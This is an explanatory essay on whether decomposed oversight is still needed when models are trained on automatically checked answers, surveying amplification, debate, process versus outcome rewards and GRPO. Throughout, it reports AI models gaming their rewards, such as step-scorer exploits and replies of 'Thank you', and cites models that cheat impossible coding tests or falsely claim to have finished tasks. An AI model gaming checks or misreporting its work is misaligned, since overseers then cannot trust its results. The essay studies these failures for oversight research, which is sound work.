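# Where decomposed oversight is still needed when AI is trained on automatically checked answers

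## What is decomposed oversight, and what is training on checkable answers?

Decomposed oversight is a family of methods for judging the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. To judge a long report or a large program, for example, the overseer splits the judgement into smaller parts, has people or weaker AI models check each part, and combines their verdicts. Researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, published the best-known versions in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work a person could no longer assess unaided.

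In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem, a computer program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Since 2025 developers have relied heavily on RLVR to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. RLVR seems to make decomposed oversight unnecessary in mathematics and programming, where software can often tell a right answer from a wrong one, but how far that is true depends on what the program checks and what the oversight was meant to achieve.

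### Why training needs a judge

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. The reward is only as good as the judgement behind it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that judgement can come from. An algorithm can supply the reward in the board game Go, because the rules determine who won. A person has to judge whether a car is being driven well. No single person can understand enough of an economic policy or a transit system's design to judge it, and feedback that takes several years to arrive is too slow to learn from.

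When developers can't get the judgement they want, they often reward something related that they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of rewarding user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society, where a model trained hard on satisfaction ratings might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Atari games. The experimenters trained a reward model (a neural network that predicts how a person would rate the play), froze it, and then trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

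### The proposals of 2018

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats. The expert and the copies together remain a useful training target as long as they do better than one copy alone. To compare two transit designs, the expert might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and the question about cost could be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption. The experiments covered five toy algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues concede that this shows nothing about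 whether people can decompose messy real tasks.

In recursive reward modelling, people train a first model by judging its outputs directly, then use it to help them judge a more capable one, and repeat the process. To assess a fantasy novel, a person would get a plot summary, a grammar check and an account of how the characters develop, each of which is a smaller job than writing the book. Leike and colleagues say the evaluation must cover every aspect of the output, because the new model may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They left open whether early assistants' mistakes grow into larger ones in later models.

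*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, which the debaters follow until they reach a point simple enough to settle. If both debaters have made their best arguments, that line is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

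A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The debater must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

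### Splitting the work and splitting the judgement

Decomposition can be used to produce an answer or only to judge one. *What we do and why* (2019), a progress report from Ought, a non-profit that tested decomposition on human participants, illustrates the difference with the task of listing all the nouns in a sentence. In what it calls factored generation, participants would break the task into easier ones and combine the results. In factored evaluation, they would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer, and break up only that comparison.

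Ought first worked on decomposing the generation of answers, then switched to decomposing their evaluation in March 2019. It reasoned that if experts or machines can already produce good answers, those answers should be used as they are. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and producing anything interesting by decomposition took extremely large trees of subtasks. Evaluation still led to large trees, however. In Ought's experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about the contents of a music review. Each question the judge put to the experts opened a new comparison for another judge. One such tree ran for over two months and 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict.

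An end-to-end model produces a whole answer by its own reasoning, without subtasks imposed from outside. Decomposed judging is compatible with such models, as the 2018 proposals assumed. In iterated amplification, the decomposition only generates training data, and Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model might treat a problem holistically. Irving and colleagues stress that debate does not restrict how the debating models are built, since a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones. The success of end-to-end models is therefore evidence against decomposition as a way of doing the work, but it does not settle whether anyone still needs a decomposed overseer, meaning a person, model or group that judges a whole piece of work by judging smaller parts and combining the verdicts.

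### How RLVR works

RLVR relies on an automatic checker, a program that returns a verdict on the model's output. An answer matcher compares a final answer with a stored solution. A test suite runs the model's code on prepared cases, and a formal proof checker checks each inference in a proof written in a formal language.

The name RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training an open family of language models. Its developers took the usual set-up for training on human preferences and replaced the reward model with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. For grade-school word problems, the function extracted the final number in the response and compared it with the answer on file. For instructions with exact constraints, it checked whether the response obeyed them. *Reinforcement Learning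 from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models after their initial training on text, describes the Tulu 3 work as a small-scale run to boost core skills and a precursor of later reasoning models. It adds that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the details. The current version of the model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the correct answer in mathematics and by running test cases in programming. It also adds a reward for using the required format. The reward does not constrain the reasoning that leads to the answer.

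The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to save money. The older standard method trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. If the $G$ attempts at a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

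$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the format reward. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the four correct attempts more probable and every token in the twelve wrong ones less probable, with a strength that depends on the advantage. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

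A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training signals for individual steps, lists this as one limitation of GRPO. Another is that every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the idea that solved the problem.

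That second limitation comes from using an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. The alternative is a process reward, which depends on individual steps and usually comes from a process reward model trained to score them. Scoring a solution step by step is itself a kind of decomposed oversight. *DeepSeekMath* tried both kinds of reward, but *DeepSeek-R1* used no learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, citing the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training.

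Human judgement still shapes RLVR through the answer or test suite attached to each task, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Someone decides once what counts as correct, and the program applies that decision to any number of attempts. This saves human work, but an error in the answer key or a gap in the tests then applies to every attempt. A wrong or bad output that a checker accepts is a false positive, and if the model finds a way to produce false positives, training will reward it for producing more.

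### Tasks without a checker

For creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated interactions with software or people, several different outcomes may be acceptable, and no fixed program can sort the good from the bad. Developers then often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. They may give it a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The judge assesses each criterion separately and the verdicts are combined into one score, so a rubric is a simple decomposition of the judgement. Yang and colleagues caution that scores from learned reward models and model judges remain proxies for what the developer wants. DeepSeek met this problem when it used learned reward models for general requests. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer exposure may lead to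 reward hacking.

People can judge some tasks without a checker much better than others. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that competent people may disagree about the result. Writing is an example, though they think human feedback on it is still reliable enough for training. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgements of the result are systematically wrong, not just varied. Their main example is using a body of research to estimate whether a new AI model is covertly pursuing its own aims. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that it is not, but all ten share an assumption that nobody has noticed. A reviewer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

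The difference matters for oversight because adding judges partly averages out their disagreements but does not remove an error they share. Training on approval makes this worse, since the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Decomposition helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this holds for research tasks like the one above, and they add that existing methods have no good way to recombine verdicts whose errors are correlated.

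### What an overseer may be needed for

Whether a decomposed overseer is still needed depends on its purpose. One purpose is to make a model more capable. A model can learn a task by reinforcement only if something distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, and iterated amplification was an attempt to provide that training signal where none existed. If an automatic checker already provides it, a decomposed overseer isn't needed for this purpose.

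Verification, or establishing that a given output is right, is a separate matter. An answer matcher works in training because the developer already has the answer, but people mostly ask a model questions they can't already answer. If a model solves 95 out of 100 practice problems, its user still can't tell from that score whether a particular new answer is right. Test suites and proof checkers can run on new work if someone has correctly specified what to test or prove.

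The remaining purpose of decomposed oversight is to notice conduct that the score does not show. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own 2026 figures for impossible coding tasks, where a test suite would reward only a model that cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

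## Did rewarding only final answers beat rewarding each step?

Rewarding only final answers mostly worked better for raising scores on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps while developing its reasoning model, found little benefit and dropped the idea. Since then, researchers have brought back step rewards to help models learn faster or from harder problems. But in the earliest experiments, rewarding only final answers did much worse at producing sound reasoning behind correct answers.

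### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. In the outcome-based version, a language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those that reached the right final answer. In the simplest process-based version, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

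Other versions added a reward model, either to choose among the 96 solutions or to supply the reward in training. A process reward model learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in each solution, while an outcome reward model learned only from whether the final answer was right.

The experimenters measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Among problems with a correct final answer, trace error is the share in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

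| Training, and how the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement on final answers; outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement on an outcome reward model's scores; same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on final answers; outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
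| Imitation, then reinforcement on step scores; process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, the two approaches got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. The outcome-based version needed much less from people, who had to supply only a number for each problem instead of a worked solution, but its reasoning was wrong more often. Uesato and colleagues report a best trace error of 12.4% for reinforcement directly on final answers, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. In one example, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and got the right answer.

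Two details weaken the contrast. First, the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both had to find an error and rises to 22.8% if one was enough, while the 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%. Second, the 12.4% comes from a model that had seen only five worked examples. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%. Rewarding final answers was a poor way to teach sound reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have damaged it in a model that had already learned it.

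The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its judgements of individual steps agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other areas, bad conduct such as manipulating users can improve the measured outcome.

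They therefore recommended outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback for the rest. They noted that process-based feedback requires people to understand the work. A developer can reward a chip layout for using little power and space without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. They expected that people would need help from methods such as amplification and debate for process-based training to compete in general.

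A year later the evidence seemed to favour step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of difficult mathematics questions. A process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. For example, a solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.405.

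When this model chose among many solutions to each test problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions and different labels, and step labels again produced the better model.

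All of these tests used the scorer to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained by reinforcement learning against the scorer, so it had no chance to learn which flawed solutions the scorer would accept.

### Training on final answers at scale

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without human-written reasoning to imitate. The company suspected that human ways of solving problems might keep a model from finding better ones. R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative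 approaches, although it received no direct reward for either.

DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process reward models, and they give three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people do not scale.
- A learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

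They still found that process reward models ranked finished responses well, which agrees with the OpenAI result. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefits were small compared with the extra computation these models required.

The researchers also tried a form of decomposition in which the model broke its answers into parts and searched over possible continuations, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches over moves. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, so they limited the search, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a second model to identify promising partial answers.

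DeepSeek is reporting engineering experience. It gives no scores for its runs with step rewards and cautions that its failures do not prove the methods unworkable. R1-Zero's results show that a large model can become very good at mathematics without step supervision, but they do not show that step supervision would have made it worse. Model size also mattered, since similar training did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of DeepSeek's 7- and 16-billion-parameter models.

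Final-answer rewards also left the reasoning hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes switched languages in the middle of a solution, and this went unpenalized because the program checked only the answer. For the finished model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though it slightly reduced performance.

### A theorem about learning from totals

R1-Zero might have succeeded only because DeepSeek had the resources to use an inefficient method, since one verdict on a 100-step solution seems to carry much less information than a verdict on each step. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, rewarding only final answers is at most modestly less efficient than rewarding each step.

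In their setting, an attempt has $H$ steps (the horizon), and each step earns a true reward. With process supervision the learner sees every step's reward, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. The learner can still search for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total for a policy $\pi$, which is a way of choosing steps, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the average that the fitted rule $\hat r$ predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

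$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rules, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The error shrinks as attempts accumulate, and the learner can then use the estimated step rewards in any method designed for process supervision.

The proof shows that the fitted rule's errors on individual steps cannot keep cancelling in the total if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and leave it by different routes. The rule might overrate a step before that situation and underrate one after it, so that the errors cancel in one attempt. But other attempts combine those steps with different ones, and some of their totals will be wrong.

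The result therefore depends on the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$, which is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts do. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the choices in the recorded attempts were random, and $\pi$ always takes the first option. Only one recorded attempt in $2^{20}$, or about a million, will match $\pi$ from start to finish. But half of the recorded attempts take the first option at any given step, so $C(\pi)$ is only 2, provided the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices.

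For a language model, the situation includes all the text written so far. Two different routes therefore never lead to the same situation, the last step identifies the whole attempt, and the coefficient in the example goes back up to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-by-token generation when they apply their result to a method that trains on preferences between outputs. The theorem still holds for language models, but its guarantee is too weak to explain why R1-Zero learned so well.

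Even with good coverage, "no harder" holds only up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. Solving the bound for $n$ gives a number of attempts proportional to $H^3$, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps and a million for a hundred. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove such factors.

A more basic limit for oversight is that the theorem defines the total reward as the sum of the true step rewards. An answer matcher gives full marks to a solution that says there are two days in a day if the final answer is correct, so its score does not add up the quality of each step. The theorem concerns how efficiently a model can learn a goal that the final score already captures, so it does not apply to faults that the score misses.

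### Why adding up step scores invites hacking

The way training combines step scores partly explains DeepSeek's trouble with reward hacking. Reinforcement learning usually values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose a scorer rates the steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and those of another 0.7 and 0.7. The first sums to 1.9 and the second to 1.4, so training favours the first, even though its last step is probably wrong and one wrong step can ruin a solution. A model can also raise its total by adding more steps that score well.

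Taking the lowest step score removes both problems. The first solution now scores 0.1 and the second 0.7, and an extra step cannot raise the score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used this idea in a training method called PURE. PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as its value, and gives later steps nothing.

The step scorer was trained on OpenAI's 800,000 human labels and then used to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When the step scores were added together, training collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave high marks to opening steps that analyzed the problem, so the model learned to write those and leave out the solution. When only the lowest step score counted, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The results were about as good as those from training on final answers, and took roughly 30% as many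 updates.

The model still learned to exploit the scorer by update 270. It began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processed text from left to right, so its ratings of these openings could not reflect the missing solution that should have followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

The best results came from adding correct answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems, which kept training stable. This combination averaged 53.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for a model trained on final answers for every problem and 39.5 before training. Nine-tenths of the improvement over final answers alone came from one benchmark, where the combination scored 82.5 and final answers alone scored 60.0. The combination also scored highest with two other starting models, beating final answers alone by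 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Final-answer checks did not prevent every failure. In a run that gave step scores double weight, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The step scorer could in principle have caught the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

### Step signals from final answers

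Some newer methods give rewards to steps without anyone judging the steps. In PRIME, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes, the step rewards come from outcome labels alone. A second language model learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong, and the reward for a piece of text depends on how much more probable this second model makes it than a reference model does. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to the actions of an AI agent. The reward for action $a_t$ is

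$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, both probabilities take the earlier events into account, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the second model gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the probabilities are the other way round, the reward is about $-0.69\beta$.

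These rewards spread the final verdict over the steps and add no new judgement about whether a step is valid. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that do without step labels, including one that fills in missing labels based on whether the final answer was right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), a forerunner of PRIME, reports that adding real step-level data did not make its scorer better at picking correct solutions. The gain from PRIME looks small in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, where a model trained with it averaged 48.9, against 48.3 for their own model trained on final answers.

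Jia and colleagues provide some theoretical support for deriving step rewards from outcomes. A learner that can restart from any point in an attempt and continue to the end can estimate how much a step raises the expected final reward compared with the average step from that point. They proved that rewarding this difference leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. This kind of step reward therefore also misses whatever the outcome reward misses.

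### Step scorers for problems the model cannot yet solve

A model learns nothing from final-answer rewards when all its attempts at a problem fail, which happens often. In *VeriGate*, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every sampled attempt on 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in a harder collection. One pass of training on final answers lowered these figures only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, VeriGate trains on the answer checker alone. When all fail, it uses a learned step scorer. Each step is credited with its own score plus those of all later steps, relative to the average for the problem. This is still a sum, but comparing attempts at the same problem cancels any increase they all share equally.

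The developers report an average relative gain of about 12% across six benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of it comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or from two problems to three out of 30. In percentage points, the average gain over ordinary training was about 1.6.

Training on step scores alone mostly taught a model to earn high scores from the one scorer it had trained against. That scorer gave the model an average of 0.51 and VeriGate 0.20. A different step scorer, which neither model had trained against, gave the model 0.03 and VeriGate 0.14. Their rewards from the answer checker were nearly identical, at 0.017 for the model and 0.016 for VeriGate.

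Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scorer only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. Final-answer training penalises these correct steps along with the rest, while their method gives them a partial reward. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, their method beat final-answer training by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three models. An older method that mixed the average step score into every reward did worse than final-answer training on all three.

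Even this limited use of a scorer led to reward hacking. The model learned to split its work into many small steps, which put more of the text before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the mistake.

They also proved a result that seems to contradict Jia and colleagues. In a tree of possible solutions with $H$ levels and very few correct paths, a learner needs at least about $2^H/H$ attempts with final-answer rewards, but at most about $H$ with rewards for correct beginnings. For 20 levels, that is about 52,000 attempts against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The two theorems are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that recorded attempts already cover what a good policy would do. In the tree, the learner has to find a correct path itself, and final-answer rewards give it no guidance until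 it does.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program, on the grounds that learned scorers bring back the gaming and opacity that automatic checkers had removed. Each basic operation has declared input and output types, and the program checks every step against them. No one has to label steps, but the check is limited to types. It can confirm that a step returned a list of dates, for example, but not that the task called for one.

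### Credit assignment and oversight

Most of this newer work is about credit assignment, which means finding out which steps helped or hurt the result. The papers measure success mainly by final-answer accuracy. For oversight, a step verdict would also have to count when the final answer is right. VeriGate excludes this by design, since it uses only the answer checker's result whenever any attempt succeeds. Liu and colleagues' method looks for mistakes only in failed solutions. Under either method, a correct answer reached through bad reasoning earns the full reward.

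PURE comes closer to oversight because it draws on human judgements of individual steps and adds step scores to the answer reward, so a bad step can lower the total reward for a correct solution. Unlike Uesato and colleagues in 2022, Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning behind correct answers improved.

Using a learned step scorer for oversight would also make hacking harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues and VeriGate both identified hacking by comparing step scores, which rose, with the answer checker's results, which stayed flat or got worse. On a task without an automatic checker, a developer would see only the rising scores.

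## What is left to check in mathematics once answers and proofs are machine-checked?

What is left to check depends on what the machine checked. A match with an answer key does not show that the reasoning was sound. A language model can grade a proof written in ordinary language, but such graders still accept some flawed proofs. DeepSeek split the judgement into parts to train a more trustworthy grader. A formal proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, but people must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. They may also have to work out why the result is true and whose ideas it uses.

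### Right answers and the reasoning behind them

In DeepMind's 2022 experiments, a model rewarded only for final answers often reached them through faulty reasoning. Two papers on newer models seem to disagree about whether RLVR has the same effect.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it encourages correct reasoning without ever checking it. They started from a puzzle about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts reaches the right answer. A model trained with RLVR beats the model it started from when $K$ is 1, but the starting model often catches up when $K$ is large. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions sooner that it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the starting model's right answers were lucky, so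 they defined CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought). If $G$ attempts include $C$ right answers, and $D$ of those also have correct reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn at random all fail. Suppose four of eight attempts have the right answer but only one has correct reasoning. For two draws, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25.

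Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain of reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it disappeared on another that has many physics problems.

They also offer a theorem to explain the result. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, $\beta$ the chance when it is flawed, and $p$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. With many attempts per question, the average advantage in GRPO, the training algorithm from DeepSeek, approaches

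$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, training favours it on average.

Training can reward individual flawed solutions even when flawed reasoning has a negative advantage on average. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of about +0.97 and flawed reasoning about −0.24. But 57% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of them gets the same advantage as a sound solution, about +1.18. A shortcut that nearly always reaches the right answer would gain as much as sound reasoning or more.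 Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce such biases. When they repeated the training themselves, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model uses its written reasoning and whether a reader could get the answer from that reasoning.

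To measure use, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to the answer it produced in the full run, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

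Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is measured by deleting the answer from the text and having another model work it out twice, once with the question in view and once from the reasoning alone. A response scores 1 if that model's two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithmic exercises. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as one trained to reason first. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 18 percentage points.

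These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because a small model can learn to solve many of these puzzles without writing out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues also found improvement on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. RLVR seems to improve written reasoning when a model needs that reasoning to get the answer.

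But neither CIR nor SR measures whether the reasoning is valid, as the paper's own example from MATH shows. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculated half of 6 times 1.5, and also got 4.5. The answer depends on this reasoning and a reader can recover it from the reasoning, even though the model described the wrong shape.

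Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found a sharper trade-off in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They first taught it to write grade-school mathematics in a fixed format, then rewarded only final answers. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. In another run, a program also extracted the intermediate calculations and rewarded the correct ones. Accuracy was then 76.3%, and the final answer matched the reasoning in 88.9% of responses. The share of correct calculations was 90.5%, compared with 65.8% when only final answers were rewarded. An automatic checker can therefore do part of the oversight of reasoning too, if the work contains claims a program can test. A program can test arithmetic, but that test would not show whether a solution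 was right to use a triangle rather than a square.

### How DeepSeek trained a judge of proofs

Many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek first needed a way to judge proofs, because models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

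The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. From these scores a second model, the verifier, learned to list the problems in a proof and then give its own score. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

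where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the mathematicians' score, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns 0.5.

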